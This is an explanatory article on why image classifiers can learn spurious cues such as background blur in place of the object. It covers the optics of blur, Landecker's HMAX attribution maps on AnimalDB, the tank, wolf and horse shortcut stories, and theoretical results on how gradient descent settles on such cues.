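# Image classifiers that learn background blur instead of the object: the evidence on spurious correlation, overfitting and shifted test data

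## How background blur can stand in for an object

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list. The list may be long ("tench", "school bus", "golden retriever") or have only two entries, such as "contains an animal" and "contains no animal". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate a label from an image's colour values using millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network by running it on photographs that people have already labelled and adjusting the numbers step by step so that its answers increasingly match the labels. They do not program in a description of an animal.

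A network with enough adjustable parameters can memorize the correct labels for its training photographs, so labeling them correctly proves little. Developers therefore set aside a random part of the collection before training, then measure how often the network labels these held-out photographs correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this random split draws the training and test photographs from the same distribution, so the two sets differ only by chance. Researchers call this an in-distribution or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test; a plainer name is same-source test.

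Such a test measures how often the label is right, but a network can get the label right without recognising the object. It can use any image property that helps separate the categories as a cue, such as fur, the outline of a leg, green grass or the sharpness of the background. Some cues belong to the target category, which is what the developers want the classifier to recognise. Others only accompany it in the photographs, like the blurred backgrounds that a network turned out in 2014 to be using as evidence of animals. A spurious correlation is an association of this second kind, which holds in a dataset but is not part of what defines the category. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails when the correlation changes.

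### Why blur goes with some subjects

A lens can focus on only one distance at a time. A point at that distance forms a point on the camera's sensor, while a point nearer or farther away forms a small disc, the blur circle. Depth of field is the range of distances over which these discs are too small to notice, and background blur is the loss of sharpness in whatever lies beyond it. For a simple thin lens, the diameter of the disc is

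c = (f/N) × |S2 − S1|/S2 × f/(S1 − f)

where c is the diameter of the blur circle on the sensor, f is the focal length of the lens, N is the f-number (the "5.6" in "f/5.6"), S1 is the distance at which the lens is in focus and S2 is the distance of the background. All the lengths are in millimetres. The first factor, f/N, is the width of the lens opening. The second grows from 0 towards 1 as the background recedes behind the subject. The third is the magnification, meaning the size of the subject's image on the sensor divided by the size of the subject itself. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBokeh*, a method for changing the blur in finished photographs, start from an equivalent formula and convert its result into pixels: multiply by the width of the image in pixels and divide by the width of the sensor.

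Take a sensor 36 mm wide, a subject in focus at 10 m and a background at 50 m. With a 400 mm telephoto lens at f/5.6,

c = (400/5.6) × (40,000/50,000) × (400/9,600) ≈ 2.4 mm

and in an image 256 pixels wide, a typical size for a classifier's input, that disc is about 17 pixels across. Leaves and grass stems at 50 m dissolve into smooth patches of colour. With a 28 mm wide-angle lens at f/8,

c = (28/8) × (40,000/50,000) × (28/9,972) ≈ 0.008 mm

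which comes to about a twentieth of a pixel. For the classifier, that background is perfectly sharp.

Most of this 300-fold difference comes from the focal length. When the subject is much farther away than the focal length, the formula reduces to roughly (f²/N) × (1/S1 − 1/S2), so doubling the focal length makes the blur circle four times as wide, while halving the f-number only doubles it. The choice of focal length depends largely on the subject. At 10 m, the 400 mm lens captures a width of about 86 cm, so a fox 60 cm long fills about 180 of the 256 pixels. The 28 mm lens captures almost 13 m, and the same fox shrinks to 12 pixels. A photographer uses the short lens for a valley or a street but needs the long one for a portrait of a wild animal that will not let people come near, and the long lens also blurs the background.

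In the Corel stock library, which vision researchers have used for years, the animals are in sharp focus at the centre against a mostly blurry background, while the pictures without animals are mostly landscapes in sharp focus throughout, according to *Animal Detection in Natural Images* (Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner, 2013). *Animal detection in natural scenes* (Wichmann, 2010) reports results consistent with the hypothesis that photographers have already separated most of the animals from their backgrounds in commercial stock collections. In *How Natural are Natural Scenes?*, Drewes, Huebner and colleagues called the consistent depth of field in the Corel animal pictures an artefact of photography. They thought it explained why a simple classifier could separate animal from non-animal pictures with 78% accuracy using only the frequency, orientation and location of detail in the image. The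 classifier could also use other differences in detail, so the 78% doesn't measure the effect of blur alone.

People do not seem to need background blur to spot animals. They still do so extremely fast in the All Natural Images Database, a newer collection described by Zhu and colleagues that lets researchers cut animal and non-animal pictures out of the same scenes.

Neural networks can detect blur. Entezari and Bair, in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, examined AlexNet, an early and much-studied network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They noted that birds, insects and many other subjects in image datasets appear sharp against blurry backgrounds, which makes blur a good guide to where the object is. In the network's second layer they found units that responded most strongly to out-of-focus regions, and they estimated that 36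 of the layer's 256 units responded mainly to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas. Later layers can therefore use information about blur, but this doesn't show that the final label depends on it, because these units could just as well help the network find the outline of a bird.

The association between blur and subject also depends on who takes the photograph. Shallow depth of field is a signature of professional photography, as McCloskey, Chen and Yu point out in *Focus Manipulation Detection via Photometric Histogram Analysis*. For a long time it required an expensive camera with a good lens, while phones, with their small apertures, kept the whole scene sharp. By the formula, a phone with a 6 mm lens at f/1.8 and a sensor 8 mm wide, pointed at the same fox and the same background, produces a blur circle of about a twentieth of a pixel, no more than the wide-angle lens did. Newer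 phones add the blur afterwards in software ("portrait mode"), so it appears behind whatever the owner likes to photograph. A correlation that is strong in a stock library may therefore be weak or absent in a folder of family snapshots. Photographic habits also vary with subjects other than animals. In photographs from the web, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that captions about football go with longer focal lengths than captions about plots of land.

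### A dataset of 1,000 photographs

Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs with an animal, of which 450 have a blurred background, and 500 without an animal, of which 50 have a blurred background. If a classifier trained on it learns only the rule "blurred means animal", it correctly labels the 450 blurred photographs with an animal and the 450 sharp photographs without one. Its accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, even though it ignores the animals.

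A same-source test uses another 1,000 photographs from the same source. The proportions are the same apart from chance, so the rule again scores about 90%, give or take a percentage point, and the result gives no sign of a problem.

A shifted (out-of-distribution) test uses images collected or altered so that some property differs from the training images. Suppose the test has 500 animal photographs and 500 others, and a rule labels a photograph "animal" if its background is blurred and "other" if it is not. If half of the photographs in each category have blurred backgrounds, the rule gets 250 right in each and scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. If the association is reversed, so that 50 of the animal photographs and 450 of the others have blurred backgrounds, it gets 100 right out of 1,000 and scores 10%. When the two categories are the same size, the rule's accuracy depends only on the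 blur and equals (a + 1 − b)/2, where a is the share of animal photographs with a blurred background and b is the share of the others with one.

Sorting the original 1,000 photographs by both category and blur reveals that the classifier relies on blur. Accuracy within each of the four resulting groups (group accuracy) is 100% for blurred animal photographs and sharp photographs without an animal, and 0% for sharp animal photographs and blurred photographs without an animal. The worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%, even though the average is 90%. But to compute it, someone must already suspect blur and record it for every photograph.

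### Overfitting and shortcuts

People often say that a network that fails in this way has "overfitted to the dataset". Strictly speaking, overfitting is a different fault, in which a model fits peculiarities of its particular training sample, so that its accuracy drops even on new images from the same source. In the extreme case, a program stores all 1,000 training photographs with their labels and guesses the label of any new photograph. It scores 100% on the training photographs and 50% on new ones from the same source.

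| Decision rule | Training photographs | Same-source test | Blur evenly spread | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store every training photograph, otherwise guess | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Blurred means animal" | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| "Blurred means animal", with the 100 exceptions stored | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Recognise the animal, with one error in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

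The same-source test can identify the program that stores every training image, but it cannot distinguish the blur rule from a classifier that recognises animals and errs one time in ten, since both score 90%. Geirhos and colleagues likewise distinguish overfitting features, which give the right output on the training images but not on the same-source (i.i.d.) test, from shortcut features, which pass that test but fail on data that differ systematically from it.

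To show the effect, they also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in simple drawings. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It did very well on new drawings with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, which revealed that it had relied on position. These drawings are much simpler than wildlife photographs, but they show that a real network can pass a test on data from the same source as its training data by using a rule its makers did not want.

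The looser usage of "overfitting" makes some sense if the whole collection is treated as a sample of all the photographs in the world, because a rule that works only within the collection has then fitted a peculiarity of the sample. Bell and Wang (2024) use the word this way in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, where they write that a model relying on correlations that do not hold at test time is said to have overfit. The practical problem with this usage is that adding more photographs from the same source, a standard remedy for overfitting, does nothing against the blur rule, which would score 90% on a million photographs with the same proportions.

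The two faults can also occur together, as in the third row of the table, where a network uses blur to classify most photographs and memorizes the 100 that do not fit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that very large networks are especially prone to this. A developer would notice the gap between 100% and 90%, attribute it to overfitting and close it with more data, but the network would still rely on blur.

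### When context is legitimate evidence

The background can also help a classifier identify an object. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against dismissing whatever often appears alongside an object as spurious. Its examples include a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without the owners beside it, and a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. It cites an experiment on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier had got wrong. The experiment used only one collection, so it is unclear how much the background would help elsewhere. The paper also shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background misleadingly suggests a snow leopard.

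Whether a cue is spurious depends first on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with a classifier for landbirds and waterbirds. If the developers want it to identify the bird, a lake in the background is a spurious cue, however often waterbirds sit on lakes. If they want it to identify the habitat, the lake is relevant evidence and the bird's shape is spurious. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 used "spurious" in its statistical sense, a correlation without a causal link. Far more often, the word meant that a correlation would not hold on new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), was harmful (80) or was not one a human would use (53).

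The link between foxes and background blur has less basis in the world than the link between waterbirds and lakes. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in the sampling of the data. Waterbirds live near water whether or not anyone photographs them, but a fox's background is blurred only in a photograph. The shyness of foxes contributes, because it leads photographers to use a long lens, but the blur itself depends on equipment and framing, which can change from one photographer to the next while the animal stays the same.

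Blur can still be valid evidence for other purposes, such as working out which part of a picture the photographer wanted people to look at. It would even be useful for detecting animals if every future photograph came from the same stock library and 90% accuracy were good enough. But relying on blur to detect animals is a mistake when the photographs may come from somewhere else. Suppose a conservation group applies the blur rule to pictures from a fixed forest camera whose small wide-angle lens keeps everything sharp. The rule will classify every picture as having no animal. If nine in ten frames happen to be empty, it will still score 90% without detecting any animals.

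## The animal photographs with blurred backgrounds

The 2014 case comes from a doctoral dissertation at Portland State University. HMAX, a network modelled on the visual cortex, had interested computational neuroscientists partly because it could separate photographs with an animal from photographs without one about as accurately as people who saw each picture only briefly. Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, trained a version of HMAX on the same photographs and traced its decisions back to individual pixels. The evidence was on the animal in some animal pictures, but mostly in the background in others.

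The collection, AnimalDB, contains 1,200 pictures by professional photographers. Half show an animal, and the species, poses and scenery vary widely. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Landecker's network labelled about 78% of its test photographs correctly, close to the 80% that Thomas Serre and colleagues reported in 2007 for their own version of HMAX.

### How HMAX reaches a decision

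Landecker's version first converts each photograph to a 256 × 256 pixel grayscale image and strengthens its local contrast. It therefore cannot use colour to classify the image, though it can still use the texture of grass or water. The image then passes through four layers of nodes, which alternate between two kinds of calculation.

A node in an S layer compares a small part of the layer below with a stored pattern, called its prototype. Its output is

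V = exp(−α × ‖U − P‖²)

where U is the list of the node's inputs, P is the prototype, ‖U − P‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them, and α is a constant that sets how fast the output falls as the match gets worse. A perfect match gives 1 and a very poor one gives nearly 0. A node in a C layer outputs the largest of its inputs, so it keeps the best match in its neighbourhood and drops the information about where exactly that match was.

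| Layer | What each node calculates | Details |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Match between a patch of 11 × 11 pixels and an edge pattern | 8 orientations, 4 scales, 2 phases |
| C1 | Maximum over neighbouring S1 nodes | 5 × 5 neighbourhood, both phases |
| S2 | Match between a block of C1 outputs and a prototype copied from a training photograph | 7 × 7 block, all orientations, α = 5 |
| C2 | Maximum for one prototype over the whole image | All positions and scales |

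The C2 layer outputs one number per prototype. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. If the total is positive, it labels the image "animal".

The support vector machine receives only the strength of the best match to each prototype anywhere in the picture, with no indication of whether that match was on a fox or on the bushes behind it. The prototypes can come from patches picked at random, including patches of background. A smooth patch gives much the same response at every orientation, and a prototype can store that pattern as easily as the pattern of an ear. HMAX could therefore use blur as evidence in principle, but Landecker did not look for a prototype that responded to it.

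### From the decision back to the pixels

Because the last step is a weighted sum, it is easy to calculate how much each C2 number contributed to the decision. Tracing those contributions back to the pixels takes more work and produces an attribution map, a picture showing how much each pixel or region contributed.

One widely used approach calculates the gradient: how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In 2013, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, used a classifier with just two inputs to explain why they wanted something else. It computes

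f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂

For the input (3, −1) the output is 6 − 2 = 4, and for (−1, 3) it is −2 + 6 = 4. The gradient with respect to each input is 2 in both cases, so a gradient map would look the same. But the first output is positive because of x₁, and the second because of x₂. The contributions, meaning the terms of the sum, show this difference, since they are 6 and −2 in the first case and −2 and 6 in the second.

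HMAX is not a single sum, so Landecker and colleagues extended the idea to networks with several layers and called the method contribution propagation. It begins at the support vector machine, where a C2 node's contribution is its output times its weight, and works backwards one layer at a time. For any lower node i,

C(i) = Σⱼ s(i, j) × C(j)

The sum runs over the parents of node i, which are the nodes j in the next layer that take i as an input. C(j) is the contribution of parent j, known from the previous step, and s(i, j) is the share of C(j) that node i receives. For each parent, the shares of all its inputs add up to 1.

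The rule for the shares depends on the kind of parent. When the parent is a C node, the largest input receives the whole share and the rest receive nothing (inputs that tie for the maximum split it equally). When the parent is an S node, an input receives a larger share the closer it comes to its target in the prototype:

s(i, j) = exp(−α(Uᵢ − Pᵢ)²) / Σₖ exp(−α(Uₖ − Pₖ)²)

Suppose a C2 node adds 3 to the score for "animal" and took the maximum of three matches with values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.14. The S2 node with 0.14 receives the entire 3. Suppose, for simplicity, that this node has only two inputs, 0.8 and 0.6, and that its prototype is (1, 0). The inputs differ from the prototype by 0.2 and 0.6. With α = 5, the two exponentials are about 0.82 and 0.17, which gives shares of 83% and 17%, so the inputs receive contributions of about 2.5 and 0.5. The same calculation continues down to the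 pixels. Since the shares always add up to 1, the contributions of all the pixels add up to the final score.

Landecker proved that for networks made only of linear nodes, this procedure gives the same answer as rewriting the whole network as one sum and reading off the terms. As Landecker points out, the S nodes of HMAX are not linear, so the share rule for them is an approximation that the proof does not cover. The evidence for it comes from a trial on simple drawings. The network learned to tell an L from an inverted L using 20 noisy training images. Landecker then gave it pictures containing nine shapes, including one of each. The map coloured the area around the L red, for evidence towards the positive category, and the area around the inverted L blue, for evidence against it. The method had therefore found the shapes, which were the only possible clue in these pictures. A photograph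 contains many possible clues, and nobody knows in advance which of them the map should highlight.

Under the share rules, an input of 0 that matches a target of 0 receives the largest possible share, so missing edges receive as much credit as edges that are present. A smooth, blurred background can therefore appear strongly on the map, which would not happen with a method that credits only strong responses.

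The rule for C nodes is more troublesome. If a prototype's best match is in the background, with a value of 0.14, and its next best is on the animal, with 0.13, the rule assigns all the credit to the background. Yet replacing the background would only lower the C2 output to 0.13, and the label would probably stay the same. A map can therefore place all the evidence for a decision in the background even though the animal alone would have been enough.

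### What the maps showed

In the 2013 paper, Landecker and colleagues first applied the method to photographs on a task unrelated to blur. They used the chair and dalmatian pictures from Caltech101, a collection of 101 object categories that researchers often used to compare vision systems. In each of ten random splits, they trained on 30 pictures per category and tested on 30 others, using 1,000 prototypes copied from random places in the training pictures. The average accuracy was 94%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

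Some of the maps were reassuring, with blue on the dog or red on the chair. When the researchers pasted a chair and a dalmatian into one picture, the network labelled it "dalmatian", and the map showed weak evidence on the chair and strong evidence on the dog. In other correctly classified pictures, the evidence was largely in the background. One dalmatian stood in front of a pattern much like its coat, which makes that result easier to understand. The researchers could not say why the background in one of the chair pictures counted as evidence of a chair.

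They inspected the 60 test classifications by eye and judged that in 5 of them (8%) the label was right but the background seemed to contribute more than the object. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 18%. They did not define a measure of what counts as background-driven, and they described the count as subjective. Still, they gave a count, which the animal experiment lacks.

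For AnimalDB, Landecker printed the maps of four correctly classified animal photographs. The red spots lay mainly on the animal in two of them and mainly on the background in the other two. Landecker also printed maps for three misclassified photographs. Landecker called the results surprising, went back to the photographs, and found that many of the animal pictures had blurry backgrounds, while the pictures without animals tended to be in focus everywhere. Landecker thought this bias unsurprising because professionals had taken all the photographs.

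Zhu and colleagues had described the same contrast in the Corel stock library the year before. It is also a good explanation for the red spots, but the maps showed only where in the picture the evidence was. Landecker suggested blur afterwards, having looked at the photographs and noticed a difference between the two halves of the collection.

### The missing measurements

Backgrounds behind animals differ from landscapes in more than sharpness. They may contain more grass and fewer buildings, the horizon may be higher or missing, and the camera is usually closer to its subject. Any of these differences could have caused the red spots in the background of a grayscale picture, and a map of locations cannot distinguish their effects from those of blur.

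Spots near the animal are ambiguous for another reason. An S2 node covers a 7 × 7 block of C1 nodes, which, judging by the layer dimensions, corresponds to a square at least 43 pixels wide, about a sixth of the image's width. A node centred on the background can easily take in part of the animal's outline, where animal and background meet. Red spots on the animal are not conclusive either. When everything else is out of focus, only the animal has fine edges, so a network that responds to any sharp patch surrounded by smoothness would also produce red spots there.

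Landecker did not count how many decisions on AnimalDB rested on the background, or on blur in particular. The dissertation also does not report how many of the 600 animal photographs have a blurred background, or how many of the 600 others do. Those two counts would show the highest accuracy that a rule using only blur could reach. To reach 78%, such a rule would need the share of blurred backgrounds to be 56 percentage points higher among the animal photographs than among the others, for example 70% against 14%.

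Landecker could have used the same records to calculate group accuracy and check whether errors are more common among photographs whose background blur is unusual for their category. The three misclassified photographs in the dissertation are too few to tell.

Landecker's dissertation shows that some of the evidence used by a network with respectable accuracy came from outside the animal, at least according to a method that had passed a simple check. It is plausible that the network was detecting blur, but Landecker did not test this. The most direct test would have been to blur parts of the landscapes and check whether the label switched to "animal", or to photograph animals with everything in focus and check whether the network still detected them. Whether maps like Landecker's can reveal blur at all later became a research question.

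### The story as people retell it

Melanie Mitchell, who supervised the dissertation and co-wrote the 2013 paper, included the case in her 2019 book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, briefly retells it. In the review's account, a graduate student seemed to have trained a network to pick out photographs with animals, but looked more closely and realised that it "was not recognizing animals" and was instead classifying pictures with blurry backgrounds as animal pictures.

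Those words are the reviewer's paraphrase. In the sentences the review quotes, Mitchell makes the general point that a machine learns the statistical associations in its training data, including those irrelevant to the task. This point is sound and does not depend on the details of AnimalDB.

The paraphrase goes well beyond what the experiment showed. Landecker found that most of the evidence came from the background in some pictures and from the animal in others. The animal was the main source in two of the four maps for correct animal decisions, yet in the retelling the network does not recognise animals at all. The retelling also changes "the background" to "the blur in the background", although nobody had observed the network's response to blur separately. It has the student discover this by examining the network, whereas Landecker noticed the blur by examining the photographs. Anyone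 who knows only the short version will reasonably assume that the network was tested on blurry pictures without animals and classified them as "animal".

### Whether people use the same cue

Serre and colleagues had argued that HMAX approximates the workings of the mammalian visual cortex, partly because it scored about as well on AnimalDB as people who saw each picture very briefly. Landecker concluded that if the network partly relied on a photographic artefact, the similar scores were weaker evidence that it processes images as people do, but allowed that the claim about the cortex might still be true.

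The argument would fail if people relied on the same artefact. Psychologists had been studying that question for years using the power spectrum. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine and in every direction. The power spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where its crests fall. The amplitude spectrum is the square root of the power spectrum. A blurred background weakens the fine waves. In 2003 Antonio Torralba and Aude Oliva suggested that simple statistics of the spectrum predict whether a scene contains an object such as an animal. Drewes (2006) found in a doctoral thesis that even a coarse version of the amplitude spectrum was enough to classify animal pictures successfully.

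A computer program can therefore use the amplitude spectrum. To test whether people do too, Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Classification of Natural Scenes*, gave 400 photographs the same amplitude spectrum. The program's performance fell to chance because it used only the spectrum. People did only slightly worse than before, and they still found the same pictures easy, even though the differences in spectrum that supposedly made them easy were gone.

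In 2010, Wichmann and three co-authors also concluded, from a larger set of experiments, that people are exceedingly unlikely to use spectral differences when they spot animals quickly. In the first two experiments, people's performance was essentially independent of the power spectrum. A computational analysis showed that pictures with a strong spectral cue tended to be easier, but not because of the cue. They proposed that the photographer's separation of animal and background both changes the spectrum and makes the animal easier to see. A third experiment gave results consistent with this.

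Blur could still help people in another way, because equalising the spectrum removes a statistic of the whole image, and an animal can still stand out from its background. Wichmann and co-authors themselves thought that the photographer's separation of the two might speed up detection. Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having found that people detect animals quickly in the All Natural Images Database. They measured the average difference in amplitude spectrum between pictures with and without an animal at less than 12% of a standard deviation in that database, compared with 33% in Corel. People can therefore detect animals quickly without the photographer's help.

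Nobody ran a comparable test on Landecker's network, but the human experiments are a useful model for one. They also began with a cue that correlated with correct answers, then removed it to see whether performance fell. People's performance hardly fell. The correlation had suggested that they relied on the cue, but it turned out to have another cause.

### Tanks, wolves and horses

Three similar stories circulate widely, and they differ a great deal in what stands behind them.

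The oldest story concerns a neural network that the American military supposedly trained to find tanks in photographs. It did well on held-out pictures but failed in use, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, or the reverse in some versions. Nobody has traced the story to a documented experiment. Such a failure is quite possible, but the story is not evidence about image classifiers.

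In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They chose 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, because they wanted to know whether explanations of individual decisions would help people notice the fault. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two errors that a snow detector would be expected to make. At first 10 of the students trusted the classifier; after they saw maps of the image regions behind each decision, 3 did. The experiment also confirms that a classifier can learn snow when snow is enough to separate the training pictures. It does not measure how often this happens by accident, although people often cite it as if the fault had been accidental.

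Of the three, the evidence is strongest for the horse classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image statistically. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and its test accuracy was excellent. For some horse pictures, the attribution map put most of the evidence in the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

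So far this case resembles Landecker's, in that a map highlighted something other than the object and a second look at the collection revealed a likely reason. But Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's decision became much weaker, while that of a neural network trained for the same task hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse". A tag is much easier to cut and paste than background blur, because it sits in a corner, separate from the rest of the picture.

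They also used a method that groups similar attribution maps to sort the classifier's decisions on horse pictures into four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, detecting the tag in upright pictures, detecting it in wide ones, and detecting hurdles and other riding equipment. Only a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so the classifier needed something else for the rest. A similar mixture of strategies would also fit Landecker's maps, where the evidence lay on the animal in one picture and behind it in another.

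The horse classifier had learned a shortcut. The tags occur in the test pictures too, and the classifier did well on those, so it had not overfitted in the strict sense, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it had "overfitted" the collection. The neural network had learned a different shortcut, which the researchers missed when they checked its maps by hand. The network accepted only square images, so a program filled in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. When the researchers filled the borders differently, the network's output changed strongly.

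## Why training can settle on blur when the animal is also visible

In a photograph of a fox, the fox is usually better evidence for the label than the blur behind it. A classifier that used the animal's shape could score higher than one that used blur, even on test photos from the same source as the training photos, and a large network has more than enough parameters to learn to use shape. Theorists have found several reasons why training may still produce a network that relies on the background. One of them applies even to a model with only two parameters.

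### A model with two cues

Let the label y be +1 for a photograph with an animal and −1 for one without. Each photograph has two measurements. Shape, s, is +1 if the outline of an animal is visible and −1 if not, so it always agrees with the label. Blur, b, is +3 for a blurred background and −3 for a sharp one, and it agrees with the label in 90% of the photographs. Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, calculates the score

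z = w_b × b + w_s × s

and answers "animal" if z is positive. The product yz is therefore positive when the answer is right. Training starts with both weights at 0 and repeats the step

w ← w + η × average of [yx / (1 + e^(yz))]

where w is the pair of weights, x is the pair of measurements (b, s), η is the step size and the average runs over all the training photographs. This is gradient descent: each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the average error measure, ln(1 + e^(−yz)), fastest.

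At the start every z is 0, so the denominator is 2 for every photograph and the first step is proportional to the average of yx. This average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 for blur and 1 for shape, so the step points along (2.4, 1). With weights of 2.4 and 1, yz is 2.4 × 3 + 1 = 8.2 for a photograph whose blur agrees with its label and −7.2 + 1 = −6.2 for one whose blur conflicts. The model therefore misclassifies every exception, although shape alone would classify every photograph correctly.

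With η = 1 the first step goes half that far, to (1.2, 0.5). From then on the exceptions count for more, because the denominator is large for photographs that the model already classifies correctly with a high score. In the second step the exceptions, at a tenth of the collection, have about six and a half times as much influence as all the other photographs together. The weight on blur falls and the weight on shape rises:

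| Steps | Weight on blur | Weight on shape | yz, blur agrees | yz, blur conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 4.1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 3.0 | −1.6 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 1.44 | 2.9 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.53 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

If training stops within the first nine steps, the classifier has 90% accuracy and labels every photograph by its blur. After the tenth step, it labels all four kinds of photograph correctly but still uses blur, so it mislabels a shifted test photograph of an animal whose background is slightly sharper than any in training (−3.3 instead of −3).

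With enough training, this reliance fades. Gradient descent on data like these approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training photographs. The smallest weights (the lowest w_b² + w_s²) for which yz is at least 1 on every photograph give this boundary. On these photographs, the condition becomes w_s + 3w_b ≥ 1 and w_s − 3w_b ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives w_s ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are 1 for shape and 0 for blur.

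The approach is extremely slow, though, because the weight on shape grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the weight on blur settles near ln(9)/6 ≈ 0.37. Blur's weight is about 6% of shape's after 1,000 steps and still almost 3% after a million.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved that, on this four-point dataset, the ratio of the two weights shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger. They call the cause a statistical skew, meaning that one combination of cue and label occurs more often than the other.

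To test this in neural networks, they made two copies of every training image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every contradicting copy. Duplicates add no new information and don't change the maximum-margin solution, but the networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable when the cue changed.

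The size of the blur measurement matters as much as its reliability. If blur takes the values ±B and agrees with the label in a share p of the photographs, then after the first training step the classifier mislabels the remaining photographs whenever B² × (2p − 1) is greater than 1. When B = 3, this happens even if blur agrees with the label in only 56% of the photographs. When B = 1, the same size as shape, the classifier labels the exceptions correctly even if blur agrees in 99%.

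### When some animals are hard to see

The two-cue model favours shape as a cue, because every animal in it is equally easy to recognise. Suppose that ten of 1,000 photographs are ambiguous, such as a fox half hidden in bracken or a log that looks like one, so that ys is 0.2 instead of 1. If one photograph in ten is an exception to the blur rule, there is a 35% chance that all ten ambiguous photographs follow it.

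In that case the maximum-margin solution changes. A classifier that uses only shape now needs a weight of 5 to give the ambiguous photographs a yz of 1. If it also uses blur, weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.22 on blur are enough, and the sum of the squared weights falls from 25 to 2.8. Training therefore moves toward a solution that uses blur, and further training won't remove that reliance. The classifier gets every training photograph right, but for a half-hidden fox against a sharp background its score is 0.2 × 1.67 − 3 × 0.22 ≈ −0.33, so it outputs "no animal".

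Nagarajan and colleagues call this second mechanism a geometric skew. It arises because classifying a few exceptions by shape takes smaller weights than classifying the whole collection by shape. They found that a maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training images grows, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder images, but did not prove this.

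Their theorem limits the cue's weight to a range that depends on r. This ratio is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone divided by the size needed for all the images. When the cue takes the values ±1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As exceptions become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the cue's weight rises to about 1 or more, enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the cue flips. If the exceptions alone need weights about as large as all the images do, r is close to 1 and the classifier stops using the cue.

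These results hold for linear classifiers under five conditions. The object must determine the label perfectly, and its appearance must have the same distribution in training and testing. The cue must be independent of the object's appearance among photographs with the same label, have only two values in training, and be a separate input to the classifier.

Blur in real photographs breaks at least three of these conditions. It varies continuously, it shares its pixels with everything else in the picture, and it is correlated with the animal's appearance, since the long lens that blurs the background also makes the fox larger in the frame. Nagarajan and colleagues chose the conditions to rule out other causes of failure, so a network can still learn shortcuts when the conditions are broken. But the formulas then cannot predict how much weight a real network will put on blur.

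### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also use blur for most photographs and memorize the rest, as in the third row of the table in the first section. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, examined why training arrives at this combination.

Researchers trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. They gave each combination of hair colour and gender the same total weight in training to keep the large groups from dominating. The smallest network made some errors on its training images, and it misclassified 25.6% of new images in the group it did worst on. The largest networks made no training errors, but they misclassified more than 60% of new images in their worst group. The largest networks still had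 better average accuracy, so a developer who compared only averages would have chosen them.

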